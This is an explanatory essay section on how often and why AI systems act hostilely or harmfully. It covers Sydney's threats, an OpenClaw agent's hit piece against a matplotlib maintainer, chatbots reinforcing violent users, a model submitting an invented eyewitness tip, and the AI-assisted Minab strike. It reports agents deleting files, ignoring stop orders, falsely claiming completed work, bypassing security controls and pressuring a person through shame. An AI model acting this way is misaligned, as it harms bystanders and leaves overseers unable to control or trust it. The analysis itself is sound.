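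To avoid depending on news reports, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system had deceived people or acted against their wishes. From 3.4 million posts, they identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, from 65 to 319. The number of posts that passed a first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people also began using agents much more. OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own through a user's accounts, came out shortly before the last month of the study. If five times as many agents were in use by then, incidents could have risen this much even if each agent behaved no worse than before.

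Few of the 698 incidents were aggressive. Typically an agent deleted files, ignored an order to stop, or claimed to have done work it hadn't done.

### Bing's threats in 2023

The best-known hostile chatbot is now several generations old. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat mode, internally named Sydney, to its Bing search engine. According to BigDATAwire (2023), Sydney threatened to ruin the reputation of a technologist who it claimed could hack it, and turned jealous and vengeful during a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Mollman (2023) reports that it had told a user "You are irrelevant and doomed" months before the public launch.

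Microsoft blamed long conversations for the strange behavior of its Bing chatbot, Sydney, saying that sessions of 15 or more questions could make it repetitive or let users provoke it (Engadget, *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*). Microsoft then limited users to five messages per session and 50 per day, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023). The limits gave Sydney fewer opportunities to become hostile, so a fall in complaints afterwards would not have shown that it had become less prone to hostility. Sydney had also made threats, but it could do little to carry them out because it could only talk.

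### An agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent running on OpenClaw called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to take part in each contribution, and Shambaugh had reserved that task for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and posted a link to it in the discussion of the code. It later published an apology. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

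The agent's operator came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator describes the project as a social experiment, denies ordering or reading the post, and recalls sending the agent short messages such as "respond how you want". The operator had switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear whose model wrote the post, and no developer has explained it. After the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, then left it running for six days.

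The agent's personality file may explain more about the attack. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. None of this resembles the elaborate prompts people use to get around a model's safety training. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

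The post looks like reactive aggression because it followed a rejection. It was also instrumental because it used shame to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave it 8 out of 9 on their scale, higher than any other incident they found. It resembles the blackmail in laboratory tests, but it was milder and targeted a real person.

### Chatbots that go along with violent people

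Several recent cases in Atherton's list involve someone who was already planning violence or losing touch with reality. Reports link ChatGPT to the planning of a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, that injured three pupils in May 2025, and to the Florida State University shooting a month earlier. ChatGPT also allegedly encouraged a man in Pittsburgh while he was stalking and threatening women. According to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*, the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026 allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene.

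These are mostly allegations, and they don't show what the person would have done without a chatbot. The entries also include no explanation from OpenAI to weigh against them. But if the allegations are true, the chatbot had the opposite fault to Sydney's, because it was too agreeable towards someone who wanted to do harm. Making it friendlier could have made the outcome worse.

An agent can also harm a stranger even when no one is hostile. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent practice tasks on random live webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model's instructions banned purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not forms in general, so it made up an eyewitness account and sent it. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective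 saw it. Anthropic says the model was producing sample content and did not intend to mislead anyone. It attributes this and similar incidents to persistence, meaning that a model that can't finish a task as instructed looks for a way round the obstacle instead of asking. According to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, OpenAI has said that agents have affected dozens of outside parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems.

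### The school in Minab

The deadliest case in the record occurred in a war between humans. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran during the first 24 hours of its attack on 28 February 2026. Two of its Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help officers choose targets and coordinate attacks.

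The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore entered Maven as a military facility and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

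Accounts of what went wrong differ. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that several failures added up. Some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale intelligence. Planners spent several minutes on work that used to take hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by roughly 90% the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site, though a review might not have caught the mistake.

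Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. In Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. President Trump has suggested Iran was at fault.

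The role of any particular model in the Minab school strike is unknown. The Washington Post reported in March that the US military was using Maven to generate and prioritise targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported in June 2026. The US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express points out that the available reporting doesn't show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he also believes a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by then, according to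 EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The public has no record for Minab like those from wargames, where researchers can read which move a model chose and why.

### More violence without an aggressive machine

Software with no hostility can increase killing by making it faster and easier. Suppose one target in every 500 on a list is a mistake. An army that prepares 50 targets a day will make one mistake every ten days. With software that prepares 1,000 a day at the same accuracy, it will make two a day. If the software's error rate is a quarter of the staff's, the army will still make one mistake every two days, five times as many as without the software.

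This assumes that the army uses its new speed to attack more places. If it struck the same targets sooner, better accuracy would reduce the deaths. Speed is more dangerous when it also leaves no time for anyone to look at a recent photograph. A government that expects to win quickly and with few losses will also demand more in a settlement, which in Fearon's model narrows the range of bargains that both sides prefer to war.

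AI also reduces the number of people needed for smaller attacks. Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether a human was behind the post attacking him, because one person with a hundred agents could now research and defame thousands of people.

### What a refusal can prevent

An AI system could reduce human violence by refusing to help with it. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their own websites. Someone acting in anger might then give up.

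A determined person can try another model, though. If five models each refuse 90% of such requests, and their refusals are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 41%. Refusal therefore protects people best when most suppliers refuse the same things, or when the work is so difficult that only a few models can do it.

Whether a model prevents violence also depends on the information it has. A model that refused to help bomb schools would have had no reason to object at Minab if its only information was a database entry for a military compound. To prevent that strike, it would have had to check the entry against newer images, or decline to recommend a target that nobody had checked recently. This kind of checking requires accuracy more than kindness. Palantir's new function is a step toward it, and a person familiar with the function told the Los Angeles Times that it has already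 caught some anomalies.

### Why human crime rates are a poor comparison

Chatbots have committed no murders, but this shows very little about their temperament, because they have no bodies and because murder is rare even among people. England in the early 1960s had 0.6 murders per 100,000 people a year, or one for every 167,000 years of human life. Counting sixteen waking hours a day, that is one murder in about 5.8 billion ten-minute periods. Even if chatbots had bodies and were as violent as people in England were then, we would expect no murders in a billion ten-minute conversations.

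Some AI systems have physical bodies and injure people. Atherton's list includes several robotaxi collisions and a humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy during a demonstration in Xinjiang. Police would count a deliberate kick by a person as assault. Unless the robot was aiming at the boy, its kick was an accident and should be compared with human accidents.

Most AI systems are also not in the situations that lead people to violence. People kill over money, jealousy and old quarrels, but a typical chatbot owns nothing and may not remember yesterday's conversation. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts, a blog, and files that preserved its memory and personality between sessions. A single case can't show that these features caused the attack, but they made it possible. A low count of incidents among systems without them is therefore weak evidence about systems that have them.

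Humans also supply most of the goals. The software executive Loris Degioanni told Live Science that an agent's autonomy begins with the tasks, tools and access that someone gives it. When a person kills with a chatbot's advice, crime statistics record one human murder, and there is no agreed way to assign a share of it to the chatbot. Assigning blame for the strike at Minab, which killed more than 150 people in one morning, would change the whole comparison. Those deaths count toward AI's total only if Maven is blamed rather than the people who ordered and approved the strike.

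Even a simple count of an AI system's hostile words depends on who is talking to it. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied people's hostility towards chatbots in 777,453 English conversations from 2023. They estimate that 0.9% of users' messages contained mistreatment, including insults, threats and attempts to force the chatbot to break its rules. The conversations came from a site where people test and compare models, so Zeng and colleagues warn against treating this as a general rate.

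Some models received 13 times as much harassment as others. Most of the difference appeared in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it came largely from which users each model attracted. Counting models' hostile replies could also mislead, because a model popular with people who enjoy provoking chatbots would look worse than an equally gentle one used mostly for homework. A fairer comparison would give people and AI systems the same job, such as answering the same angry customers with the same powers to refuse service or call the police, and count how often each made a threat.
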